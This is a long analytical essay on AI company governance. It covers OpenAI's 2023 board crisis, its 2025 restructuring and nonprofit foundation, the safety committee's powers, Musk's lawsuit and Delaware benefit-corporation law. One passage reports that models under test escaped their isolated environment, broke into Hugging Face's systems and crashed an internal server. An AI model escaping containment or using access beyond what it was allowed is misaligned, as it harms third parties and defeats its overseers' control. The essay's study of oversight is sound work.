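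Stewardship theory does not explain how to select managers carefully, though its defenders can fairly reply that a sensible principal ought to do so. Chrisman (2019), in *Stewardship Theory: Realism, Relevance, and Family Firm Governance*, criticises the theory for neglecting what happens before anyone is hired. He adds that it ignores bounded rationality, the limits on what people can know and work out, which apply to loyal managers too.

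### When mistakes harm outsiders

A frontier AI developer is very different from a family firm. If the staff of a small firm waste the afternoon, the family bears most of the cost and will probably notice. An AI developer's mistakes could mainly harm outsiders. Nearly all the studies above measured profit, growth or effort, which do not reveal that kind of harm.

The same measures may also make monitoring look worse than it is. Hasija and colleagues found that boards that put monitoring ahead of providing advice and resources may hold back strategic risk-taking and so reduce financial performance. People exposed to the risk might be grateful for that caution, even if shareholders regret the lost profits.

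Schepers and colleagues offer a partial reply, because the employees they studied felt responsible for customers as well as the firm. But customers are an easy case, because they pay the company, they can complain, and the supervisors in the study rewarded employees for serving them well.

Research on corporate social responsibility is more relevant to how companies treat the public. Hussain (2023), in *Board-level governance and corporate social responsibility*, pooled 89 studies and found that most features of board governance were associated with more disclosure about social responsibility, but only a few with better performance. A board that produces an impressive report may therefore have changed little else. Boards with a social responsibility committee tended to do better on both, which suggests that making somebody accountable for the subject helps.

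*CEO characteristics and corporate social responsibility and irresponsibility*, a meta-analysis of 420 studies, found that responsible and irresponsible conduct tended to occur in the same companies. Companies with narcissistic chief executives had more of both. So an AI company's donations or safety research are weak evidence that it behaves well elsewhere.

Dutta (2011) used the term "social stewardship" for managers and their principals putting society first, which neither agency theory nor ordinary stewardship theory explains. Dutta compared the goals of society, the organisation and its managers, and concluded that social stewardship was best for society but not viable under the business and regulatory conditions of the time. This is a theoretical argument, not a finding about real managers. If it is right, a developer that wants to serve humanity will struggle to do so until regulators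 or investors change what they reward.

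## What did OpenAI's 2023 board crisis show about nonprofit control?

In 2019, OpenAI voluntarily capped its investors' profits and placed its business under a nonprofit's board, whose members answered to no shareholder. In November 2023, that board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Five days later, he had his job back and most of the directors were leaving the board.

### A charity in charge of a business

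OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory with $1 billion in promised donations. It soon wanted far more computing power than donations could buy, so in 2019 it moved its staff and operations into a profit-making company that the nonprofit controlled. OpenAI called this a "capped-profit" structure. As Weiss describes it, investors and employees could earn up to a fixed multiple of their stake, and everything above that would go to the nonprofit. The cap was 100 times the investment for the first investors and lower for later ones. According to press rumours, the cap on Microsoft's first $1 billion was 20 times.

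The cap was meant to spread the wealth from AGI and to weaken the temptation to chase profit at the expense of safety. Weiss doubts that it could weaken that temptation. A technology company that invests in an AI developer often wants early access to the models or a big customer for its cloud computing, and a cap on returns affects neither. He cites a survey of 79 corporate investment units in which only 11% put financial goals ahead of strategic ones. A cap may even backfire, because investors who cannot share in distant gains have less reason to accept a delay now for the sake of a safer product. A cap of 100 times the original investment also does little to restrain an investor whose stake has grown only tenfold.

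The legal controls were much stronger. The nonprofit's directors chose their own successors, and the independent directors held no equity. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) quotes a notice advising every investor to view their money "in the spirit of a donation" and warning that the company's duty to its mission took precedence over profit.

Six people sat on the board in November 2023. Altman, the chairman Greg Brockman and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked at OpenAI. The other three were outsiders: Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the website Quora. The outsiders needed at least one insider's vote for a majority.

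Microsoft had no vote on the board, but it held 49% of the for-profit company, had committed up to $13 billion and supplied the computers. Altman once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off access to its servers, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 *Harvard Law Review* chapter.

### Five days in November

At noon on Friday 17 November, the board told Altman by video call that he was fired. Brockman, who was not on the call, lost the chairmanship but was to keep his job. In OpenAI's (2023) announcement that day, the directors said Altman had been "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which made it harder for them to do their work. They gave no example. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Microsoft had only a few minutes' warning. Brockman resigned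 within hours, and SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) listed three more departures, including research director Jakub Pachocki's.

By Saturday, Microsoft, the investment firm Thrive Capital and other investors were pressing for Altman's return, and OpenAI's senior managers were negotiating for it. During the dispute, Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the directors that it "cannot be your duty to allow the company to die". One of them replied that the company's destruction could be consistent with the board's mission. Sutskever later attributed a similar remark to Toner.

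The board stood by its decision on Sunday, telling staff that dismissing Altman was "the only path to advance and defend the mission of OpenAI". It replaced Murati, who wanted Altman back, with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft responded by announcing that Altman and Brockman would join it, along with colleagues, to lead a new AI research team.

On Monday, 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter saying they would leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Murati and Sutskever both signed it. Sutskever had voted to dismiss Altman three days earlier and now said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal.

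Shear was in charge for two days, until Tuesday. He threatened to resign unless the directors showed him evidence of Altman's wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. Neither of the chief executives the board appointed would defend its decision.

The board gave way that day, and news came out on Wednesday 22 November that Altman would return as chief executive, every director except D'Angelo would leave, and two new directors would join. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer seat on the board, which it later gave up. The old directors did not lose on every point, since Altman returned without his board seat and regained it only in March 2024.

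### What the review and the witnesses added

OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate Altman's dismissal. Good Morning America reported that the lawyers conducted dozens of interviews and read more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of their findings but not the report itself. According to OpenAI, WilmerHale found that the old board had acted within its broad discretion. It also found that the board had acted in a hurry, without warning key stakeholders, making a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal". According to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman Rejoins OpenAI Board of Directors* (2024), the new chair, Bret Taylor, said the review had found that the directors acted in good faith and did not foresee some of the instability that followed.

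This finding is narrower than an acquittal, though some press coverage treated it as one, including Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Altman Returns to Board After Probe Clears Him* (2024). A board with discretion to dismiss its chief executive can do so even when his or her conduct doesn't require it. The new board had replaced the old directors and had good reason to defend Altman's return, so the findings in the old directors' favour are the more convincing ones.

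More evidence came out in a lawsuit that Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, brought against Altman and OpenAI. Musk lost before a jury in May 2026 (Fortune, 2026), but the main participants testified under oath.

Sutskever testified that he had thought about removing Altman for at least a year before the vote, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). In an earlier deposition, in October 2025, he described a 52-page memo he wrote at the independent directors' request (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*). On the first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against one another. Sutskever sent the memo as a disappearing email. He kept it from Altman because he feared that if Altman heard about the directors' discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear".

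Murati supported part of this account. She said in recorded testimony that she was concerned about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", as quoted in Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Altman disputed the charge of dishonesty. He told the court there had been "misunderstandings" and said, "I was not trying to deceive the board", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

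The evidence conflicts on whether safety had anything to do with the dismissal. The law firm WilmerHale found that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Yet in one part of his memo, Sutskever accused Altman of lying to Murati about Kwon's opinion on a safety review of GPT-4 Turbo by a body known as the DSB. This complaint was about honesty, so it does not strictly contradict WilmerHale's finding. But a board that oversees safety needs true reports about safety reviews, so it can hardly separate honesty from safety. Fried and Reiter also cite a newspaper account that the directors learned of ChatGPT's release only afterward.

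The memo's evidence was weaker than its language. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. Sutskever had not asked Kwon about the GPT-4 Turbo episode and did not know whether the model had gone through the review. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", although he had not found out anything that changed his view.

### Why legal control was not enough

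Weiss distinguishes formal control, such as votes and board seats, from informal control, which belongs to anyone who can withhold something the company needs. Investors often pay in instalments and can refuse the next one. A large technology company can withhold computing power, and a celebrated founder can threaten to leave. OpenAI's board faced all these pressures at once, along with pressure from the company's staff.

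A guardian who cares only about the public may still give in to such pressure, as an example from Weiss shows. A start-up is developing a product, and a safety feature would add 10 to the product's value to society. An investor threatens to cut off all funding unless the company releases the product immediately without the feature. Losing the funding would close the company, and the product would then be worth nothing.

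| Value without the feature | Value with the feature | What the guardian does when free to choose | What the guardian does under pressure | Loss to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −15 | −5 | Cancels the product (0) | Cancels the product (0) | 0 |
| −5 | 5 | Adds the feature and releases it (5) | Lets the company close (0) | 5 |
| 5 | 15 | Adds the feature and releases it (15) | Releases it without the feature (5) | 10 |

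In the bottom row, the guardian rightly gives in, because a worse product is still better than none. An outsider who saw only the release might wrongly conclude that the guardian had sold out.

OpenAI's directors were in a weaker position than this guardian, who can at least stop a harmful product by letting the company fail. If they had refused to back down, Altman and much of the staff could have continued their work at Microsoft, which already had a licence to OpenAI's technology. McDonnell and Rozenshtein describe Microsoft's offer as essentially a plan to rebuild OpenAI inside Microsoft, where no charity would have had any control over it.

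Closing OpenAI would not have stopped the work it was doing, which undermines the argument that destroying the company could serve the mission. The argument is defensible as a statement about the charity's purpose, because a charity for the benefit of humanity need not keep its subsidiary alive at any cost. Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which destroying the company would be consistent with the mission, but that this was definitely not one of them.

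Nobody knows how many of the 700 employees would have left. Microsoft had reason to prefer a settlement, since it owned nearly half of the company whose staff it was offering to hire. The directors had to guess whether the threat was real, and if they had wrongly dismissed it, they would have lost the whole organisation.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that OpenAI had protected its board from shareholders' votes and lawsuits, but not from pressure by "superstakeholders", people and companies that supply something scarce and also own a share of future profits. OpenAI's engineers had skills that the company could not quickly replace, and many also held equity. The chapter speculates that the directors were too far from daily work to sense how staff and Microsoft would react.

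### Would a better board have won?

Weiss also doubts guardians' competence. Outside directors rarely understand a technology as well as the people who build it, and if they also distrust those people, they may block a harmless product by mistake. OpenAI's directors had to judge a person rather than a technology, but they too knew less than insiders did. Nearly everything they knew about Altman's conduct came from his subordinates. The two most important, Murati and Sutskever, then signed the letter demanding his return.

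Sutskever called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience in board matters. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, called the dismissal "amateur city" and said he never got a clear explanation of what Altman had failed to be candid about, according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster*. Nadella was not neutral, but WilmerHale's findings support the criticism.

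There is a good case that the board acted legitimately but handled the dismissal badly. It had the legal power to dismiss Altman, it seems to have acted in good faith, and misleading the board is a sound reason to dismiss a chief executive. But it could have hired an investigator first, heard Altman's side, and found a successor who supported the decision. It could also have explained the decision in terms the staff could assess, because "not consistently candid" gave 770 people almost no reason to accept the loss of their leader.

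But each of these steps would have meant telling more people about the plan, and the directors feared what Altman would do if he found out. Their majority was also fragile. In October 2023 Toner had published a paper that criticised OpenAI and praised Anthropic, and Sutskever had at one point supported asking her to leave the board. Secrecy made the vote possible, but it left nobody outside the board ready to defend the result.

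A more careful board might have kept more of the staff, leaving Microsoft fewer people to hire. OpenAI would still have depended on Microsoft for computing power. Better procedure would have improved the directors' chances, but would not have given them the control shown on the organisation chart.

### Guardians who do too much

Most critics worry that investors, founders and staff will wear mission guardians down until they do too little. Fried and Reiter agree that this can happen but argue that guardians may also do too much. Guardians are "agents without principals" because investors cannot dismiss them and bonuses cannot be tied to a goal as vague as benefiting humanity. Fried and Reiter warn of "double trouble", in which guardians misjudge a situation and both harm investors and bring about the opposite of what they wanted.

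The main comparison is with the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When the consumer-goods company Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to an eleven-seat board with nine independent directors who would choose their own successors. These directors looked after the social mission and the integrity of the brand, while Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled finance and operations. The two sides kept their disputes private for about twenty years. The directors say they persuaded Unilever in 2008 not to close a factory in Vermont.

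In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew the licence of the company that made and sold its ice cream in Israel, because its directors considered sales in the West Bank inconsistent with the brand's integrity. At least six American states told their pension funds to sell their Unilever securities. Unilever's market value quickly fell by almost $10 billion, although it had also just published disappointing results. The decision also contributed to a lawsuit with the licensee, which Unilever settled a year later by giving him the rights he needed to sell the ice cream in Israel and the West Bank for as long as he liked.

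Unilever spun off its ice-cream business in 2025. The new parent company imposed term limits that removed the chair and two other independent directors, and the rest resigned. The former directors are challenging the changes in court.

Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI. The board's action nearly wiped out the investors, and Altman stayed on while most of the directors left. Murati and Sutskever, whom they count among the company's more safety-minded researchers, eventually left to start competing companies.

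The comparison is useful, but two cases cannot support a general rule, as Fried and Reiter partly concede. One of the arrangements lasted two decades before it broke down. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes.

The harm at OpenAI is also less certain than at Ben & Jerry's. The investors faced ruin for a few days but avoided it. By February 2024 a sale of employees' shares valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. The departures of Murati and Sutskever count as harm to the mission from Altman's dismissal only if they would otherwise have stayed. Sutskever had spent a year wanting Altman gone, so he might well have left anyway.

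*Social Mission Impossible* (2024) draws the opposite lesson from Ben & Jerry's. It blames an unchecked parent company that could mistreat a subsidiary with different aims, which implies that the directors needed more protection. Fried and Reiter instead blame the directors' insulation from investors. OpenAI's case does not settle the argument, but it suggests that stronger legal rights would not have been enough. OpenAI's directors had full legal control and still lost to people who controlled what the business needed, as did the directors of Ben & Jerry's, whose powers were limited.

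Fried and Reiter's best point, which still holds despite these objections, is that a guardian that starts a fight without the means to win it can leave the mission worse off than if it had done nothing. They doubt that directors accountable to investors would have caused either crisis, and they are probably right, but such directors would have been a poor safeguard against the investors.

### Whom the staff were loyal to

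Stewardship theory counts identification with the organisation as a strength, and OpenAI's staff appeared to identify strongly with theirs. About nine in ten publicly backed their chief executive, and in doing so they defeated the board, whose legal duty was to protect the mission.

In the letter, the signatories also named Microsoft as the place they would go. Microsoft is an ordinary profit-making company, so they were prepared to give up nonprofit control altogether if they could keep their leader and their colleagues. This does not prove that they cared little about humanity, since many may have believed that the mission depended on Altman's team, and the board had given them no good reason to think otherwise. The letter is also an imperfect measure of loyalty, because some employees had shares to protect and signing was easier once most colleagues had signed.

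In the 1997 model's terms, the board had the power of its position and Altman had personal power. Personal power may well encourage stewardship, as the model predicts, but it also makes a manager very hard to remove if the board loses confidence in him.

The model also assumes that the principal stays in place. The directors thought they had trusted a manager who misled them, while Altman's account better fits a loyal manager whom they misjudged. In either case, under the model, the principal then decides how closely to monitor the manager. But at OpenAI, Altman's supporters replaced most of the board, which represented the principal.

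Sutskever testified that whoever is in charge of AGI will most likely be "very good with the way of power", and that it is very hard for someone like a saint to get there. He had lost a power struggle at OpenAI almost two years earlier, so he may have been generalising from his own defeat. If he is right, competition for the top job selects for people who can win over staff and investors, and those are the chief executives a board would have the most trouble removing.

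## What does nonprofit control of OpenAI amount to since the 2025 restructuring?

In December 2024, a year after the board crisis, OpenAI proposed ending its nonprofit's control of the business. Under the plan, a new public benefit corporation would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business", and the nonprofit would hire staff for charitable work in health care, education and science. The campaign group Not For Private Gain pointed out that the nonprofit would have had no more power over the company than any other minority shareholder. In October 2025, OpenAI completed a different restructuring that let the nonprofit keep some of its control.

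### How the plan changed

OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation with assets in California, so the attorneys general of both states supervise it. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review in October 2024, when news of the restructuring plan came out. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), her office hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to examine the deal. Her office identified the charity's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". Jennings can go to court on their behalf, although only Delaware voters elect her.

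In April 2025, a group of nonprofits, foundations and labour leaders petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to protect the charity's assets, and Not For Private Gain's open letter urged both attorneys general to keep the nonprofit in control. On 5 May, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all, but that it would remove the caps on investors' profits. Ten days later, in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), the company told Bonta that the petition contained "serious misconceptions" about OpenAI's charitable focus.

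In return for 20 concessions, both attorneys general agreed in late October not to object to the revised plan, which falls short of approving it. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), Bonta's promise not to object holds only if OpenAI gave his office accurate information and left out nothing important.

### What the foundation controls

The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds special Class N shares in the company. Most of the Foundation's powers last only as long as it keeps those shares.

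| Decision | The foundation's power | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Appointing the company's directors | It appoints all of them. | None while it holds the Class N shares. |
| Removing directors | It can remove any of them. | A two-thirds vote of shareholders can also remove directors, but the other shareholders can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. |
| Changing the company's mission or governance guidelines | Veto | The attorneys general must have 21 days' notice of a change to the mission. |
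| Selling the company or its main assets | Veto | The attorneys general must have 21 days' notice of a change of control. |
| Issuing more Class N shares, or new shares with a vote on directors | Veto | Some issues of ordinary Class B shares are exempt. |
| Changing the company's charter or bylaws | Veto if the change would hurt the Class N holder more than others | It has no veto over other changes, apart from those above. |
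| Safety and security | A committee of its board can withhold approval and stop releases. | OpenAI has not published the documents that define the committee's powers. |
| Other business, such as prices and lobbying | None directly | It can only replace the directors. |

Shareholders can remove directors, but doing so would be difficult. If every share carries one vote and the foundation votes its 26% against a removal, holders of about 90% of the other shares would have to support it. By 2026 the foundation's stake had fallen to about 22.5%, which lowers that figure to 86%. Shareholders also cannot choose the replacement. But a director who wants to keep the job might still hesitate to annoy Microsoft and the other large investors.

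A bigger weakness is that the foundation can give up its Class N shares, and Bonta's agreement leaves that decision to the foundation's own board. Surrendering the shares is not explicitly listed among the events that require 21 days' notice, though it would probably count as a change of control. Notice gives Bonta three weeks to prepare a lawsuit, with advice from experts whose reasonable fees the foundation must pay, but it gives him no veto.

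The foundation acts on safety through its Safety and Security Committee. Its chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, may attend every meeting of the company's board and sees the same information as its directors. The committee has an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. It can demand precautions or stop a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.

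Outsiders cannot tell how far this right extends. Stopping the release of a model that could help someone build a biological weapon is clearly a safety decision, but lobbying against a safety law might not count as one. Not For Private Gain (2026) asked OpenAI to reveal whether the committee had reviewed the company's contract with the Pentagon.

The definition of safety matters just as much for the company's own directors. On safety and security, they may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. On other matters, they may weigh the mission against those interests, as directors of any public benefit corporation do. A director who wants to take profit into account therefore has a reason to call a decision commercial rather than a safety matter.

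Many of the other concessions are standard agency governance. The company must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year, and its senior staff must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter. Most of its directors must be independent. It must also lend staff and technology to the foundation free of charge. If the two disagree about what the foundation reasonably needs, the foundation's board decides.

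### What the public lost

Before the restructuring, the nonprofit could manage the business itself. If it thought a product, partnership or lobbying campaign was bad for the mission, it could overrule the managers, whether or not safety was at stake. The foundation can now do this only by replacing the company's directors and hoping the new ones decide differently.

OpenAI had also reserved AGI for the nonprofit to govern, and Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI. The nonprofit could therefore have decided not to sell AGI at all. It has lost that right, and Microsoft's licence no longer has a general exclusion for AGI. Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods still expire when AGI is verified or in 2030, whichever comes first, according to Fortune (2025).

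The cost of losing the profit caps is harder to estimate, because OpenAI never disclosed them in full. Under the old structure, the nonprofit had about 2% of the equity, according to press reports from 2023, plus all profits above the caps. The table compares what the nonprofit would receive under each arrangement if the caps applied once the company had paid out $1 trillion in total, which is an invented figure. It ignores any later change in the nonprofit's stake.

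| Total profits paid out | Charity's share with the caps | Charity's share at 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $10 billion | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $20 billion | $260 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.02 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

In this example the new arrangement is better for the charity until total profits reach about $1.3 trillion, and worse above that.

The foundation would get its extra shares only if the share price rose tenfold, which would make the company worth about $5 trillion, based on its 2025 valuation. To make up the difference in the last row, those shares would have to raise the foundation's stake from 26% to about 80%. OpenAI has not said how many extra shares there are.

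The public gave up its claim on OpenAI's largest potential gains, and outsiders cannot check whether it got a fair price because they don't have the terms of the caps and the extra shares. Profits above the caps were only a possibility, though, and a capped company might never have raised enough money to earn trillions. The foundation's stake is real wealth, worth close to $200 billion by September 2026.

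### The same people on both boards

When the restructuring took effect, the foundation had the power to dismiss the company's directors, but every foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board. In using that power, the foundation's directors would mostly have been dismissing themselves.

There is a reasonable argument for this arrangement. The directors who fired Altman in 2023 knew less about the business than its managers did, whereas directors who sit on both boards learn about problems early and can press for caution before a decision is final. They must also put the mission first on both boards when they decide safety matters.

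The argument fails where the two boards' duties differ. Suppose the company wants to classify a risky contract as ordinary business so that its directors can consider the revenue. The foundation should challenge this, but the people responsible for doing so are the ones who want to sign the contract. The same problem would arise if the company asked the foundation to give up its Class N shares. Not For Private Gain questions whether even well-informed directors acting in good faith could consistently keep the two roles apart. The attorneys general require directors with both roles to take annual training on their duties, which may help those who are confused but is unlikely to stop a director who deliberately puts one role ahead of the other.

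Outsiders cannot easily check whether the foundation is independent of the company. Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reports that OpenAI did not respond when reporters asked how it would protect the foundation's independence. The company's board also decides which of its own members count as independent. In July 2026, David Vélez, who runs the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the bank BNY, joined the boards of both the foundation and the company. OpenAI's website features both banks as customers.

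The attorneys general gave OpenAI a year to find a second director who would serve only on the foundation's board. In September 2026 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined that board and its safety committee. He would meet Delaware's condition if he stayed off the company's board, but California's condition refers to a "current" foundation director, which could mean someone who was already on the board in October 2025.

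Christiano has publicly criticized OpenAI. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He asked the world to judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". Two directors like him cannot outvote the others, but they can ask awkward questions, put their dissent on record and alert the attorneys general.

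### How the committee has used its power

OpenAI's nonprofit fired the chief executive in 2023, though he soon returned to the job. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen therefore overstated his case when he told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), soon after the restructuring, that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

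Better evidence came out in May 2026, when Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He said the committee had twice formally requested the delay of a model, and that on many other occasions its requests for more information before its final review had also delayed releases. He said nobody had pushed back.

This is the only recorded use of the committee's blocking power, and it counts in OpenAI's favour. How much it counts depends on facts OpenAI has not published, such as which models were involved and how long they were delayed. A week's delay to finish some tests would be much weaker evidence of stewardship than a delay that let a rival gain months on OpenAI.

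The committee's role in OpenAI's most serious known accident is also unclear. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 27 June OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required". After the models crashed an internal server on 4 July, OpenAI patched it and resumed cybersecurity tests three days later.

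The power to stop releases could not have prevented this, because the models were still being tested. But the committee also oversees how OpenAI develops its models, which includes testing. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether staff told the committee about the earlier warning signs, so it is unclear whether the committee lacked the information it needed or had it and failed to stop the tests in time. OpenAI has since said that the committee will oversee the company's investigation.

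The committee's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the foundation employs anyone to help them. By September 2026 the foundation still had no chief executive. Its chair, Bret Taylor, who also chairs the company's board, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about safety research, which the foundation need not do itself, but his description leaves out the foundation's power to halt the company's products.

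### What Musk's lawsuit left undecided

Musk, who now owns a competitor, sued Altman and OpenAI in 2024, accusing them of breaching a charitable trust and enriching themselves unjustly. He wanted hundreds of billions of dollars in damages, Altman's removal from the board and an end to OpenAI's for-profit status, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. OpenAI's lawyers argued that his donations had no conditions attached and that the company had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind.

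On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, a nine-member jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late, as Michigan Public (2026) reported. The time limit was three years. The jury was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding and dismissed the claims, according to Fortune (2026).

The jurors answered only the questions about timing on the verdict form (The Decoder, 2026), so the court did not decide whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust, whether OpenAI had breached it, or whether anyone had profited improperly. OpenAI's win therefore does not show that it adhered to its charitable purpose.

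Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and complained that he had lost on a "calendar technicality". The judge suggested an appeal would be difficult. The legal scholar Shari Diamond said in Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026) that a jury can make a result look more legitimate, but that an advisory verdict technically has "no standing" with a higher court. An appeal would therefore have to focus on the judge's own ruling.

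Even a successful appeal might not settle the larger dispute, because the appeals court could send the case back for a decision on the merits. The attorneys general's authority does not depend on the result, because it comes from charity law and from their agreements with OpenAI. Disputes over California's agreement go to a state court in San Francisco.

### Who kept the nonprofit in control?

The evidence suggests that OpenAI kept nonprofit control more because of pressure from Attorneys General Jennings and Bonta than because of its own principles. OpenAI had itself proposed giving up that control, and it reversed the plan after Jennings had been investigating for almost seven months. Her office attributed the reversal to "engagement and prompting" by her and Bonta. Officials have an incentive to claim credit, but the order of events supports this account, and OpenAI had a strong reason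 to avoid a long court battle over its ownership.

OpenAI deserves some credit. It chose nonprofit control in 2019, when it could have set up an ordinary company. The committee could also stop releases before the agreements, since it "has and will continue to have" that power, according to Bonta's text. And OpenAI reversed its plan without a court order. But in December 2024 it had been ready to leave the nonprofit without any of these powers, and it could have dropped the practice until the attorneys general made it an obligation they can enforce.

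OpenAI's plan to sell shares to the public will strain that obligation. In July, Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* that a listing could come in 2027. New shareholders will not be able to elect directors while the foundation holds its Class N shares. Some investors may pay less for shares without that right, which would give the company and its existing shareholders a reason to want the Class N shares eliminated. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the foundation's powers and the safety committee's contract will both remain in place after the listing.

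## Does benefit-corporation status bind an AI company to its public purpose?

If the OpenAI Foundation ever gave up its Class N shares, the public's one remaining assurance would be OpenAI's status as a public benefit corporation (PBC), a legal form it shares with Anthropic. Delaware, where both companies are registered, created this form in 2013. It allows directors to put the public ahead of profit, but gives the public no way to make them do so.

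### What Delaware law requires

The eight short sections of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter require directors to balance shareholders' interests, the interests of people affected by the company, and the stated public benefit. They do not rank or weight these interests, so a board that nearly always favours profit can still say that it has struck a balance.

A court must accept a director's decision if the director was informed and had no conflict of interest, unless "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve" it. Owning shares does not normally count as a conflict. A director with a fortune in the company's stock can therefore vote to release a model that will raise the share price.

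Directors who fail to balance the three interests are also unlikely to owe damages. Delaware lets companies excuse their directors from damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty or bad faith. If a director has no conflict of interest, a failure to balance counts as neither disloyalty nor bad faith, unless the company's certificate of incorporation provides otherwise.

At least every two years, the company must send its shareholders a statement on how well it has promoted its public benefit. The board chooses the objectives and the standards for measuring progress toward them. The company does not have to publish the statement or have an outsider check it. An AI developer could set a target for the number of safety papers it publishes, meet the target and report success.

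Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance between profit and public benefit, and they need at least 2% of the shares between them. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2%. At OpenAI's valuation of about $500 billion in October 2025, 2% was $10 billion. Listing its shares would lower the threshold to $2 million, which would add to the pressure for profit but also let far more investors sue over the mission. Directors owe no duty to non-shareholders on account of the public benefit.

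A company can also stop being a PBC by simply amending its charter, as Dammann (2024) points out in *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations*. Becoming one has been just as easy since July 2020, when Delaware cut the required shareholder vote from a supermajority to a simple majority, according to the National Law Review's *Public Benefit Corporations are Going Public*.

### Two decisions by the same board

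A hypothetical AI developer is a listed public benefit corporation worth $100 billion. In March its safety team finds that a new model gives real help to people planning cyberattacks. The directors delay the release by six months, which costs the company $2 billion in revenue. In September the team warns that its fix works only some of the time. The directors read the warning, hear that a rival is about to launch, and release the model.

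| Who objects | To the delay | To the release |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders with at least $2 million in shares | They can sue, arguing that the board gave profit too little weight. | They can sue, arguing that the board gave the public too little weight. |
| A shareholder with $10,000 in shares | Must find others to reach $2 million. | Must find others to reach $2 million. |
| A hospital that hackers attack with the model's help | Has no complaint. | Has no claim under PBC law, though it could try to sue the company for its losses under ordinary law. |
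| A member of the safety team | Has no complaint. | Has no claim without enough shares. |

Both lawsuits would probably fail, because the directors informed themselves, had no conflict of interest and made a choice that a sensible person might have made. The lawsuits would be more likely to succeed if the directors had not read the warning, or if one of them secretly owned part of a customer waiting for the model. A shareholder could also accuse them of ignoring the warning in bad faith, but shareholders can bring that claim against the directors of any Delaware company, and it is very hard to prove.

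The release is also less likely than the delay to end up in court, because the people who can sue stand to gain from the release. Weiss, writing before the summer of 2026, noted that there had been no reported suit in Delaware to enforce a PBC's social mission.

The first Delaware decision on the duties of PBC directors came on 29 July 2026, and it too was about investors' money. The student-loan company MPower Financing was running out of cash in early 2025. A committee of independent directors accepted an offer from two existing lenders that would let them raise their combined stake from about 25% to nearly 85%. Other shareholders complained that the committee had not looked properly for a better deal (Greco and Guarnera, 2026, *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*).

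When an ordinary Delaware company sells control, its directors must get shareholders the best price reasonably available, a duty known as the *Revlon* rule after a 1986 case. The court held that the rule does not apply to a public benefit corporation, because directors cannot both balance three interests and pursue only one. It dismissed the suit because the shareholders accepted that the committee was independent and objected only to how it had treated their financial interests.

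The judge left open whether courts might someday apply a stricter test when a PBC's directors sell control, by examining whether they struck a reasonable balance. Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues report in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* that the judge thought MPower's committee would have passed that test.

### What an ordinary board can already do

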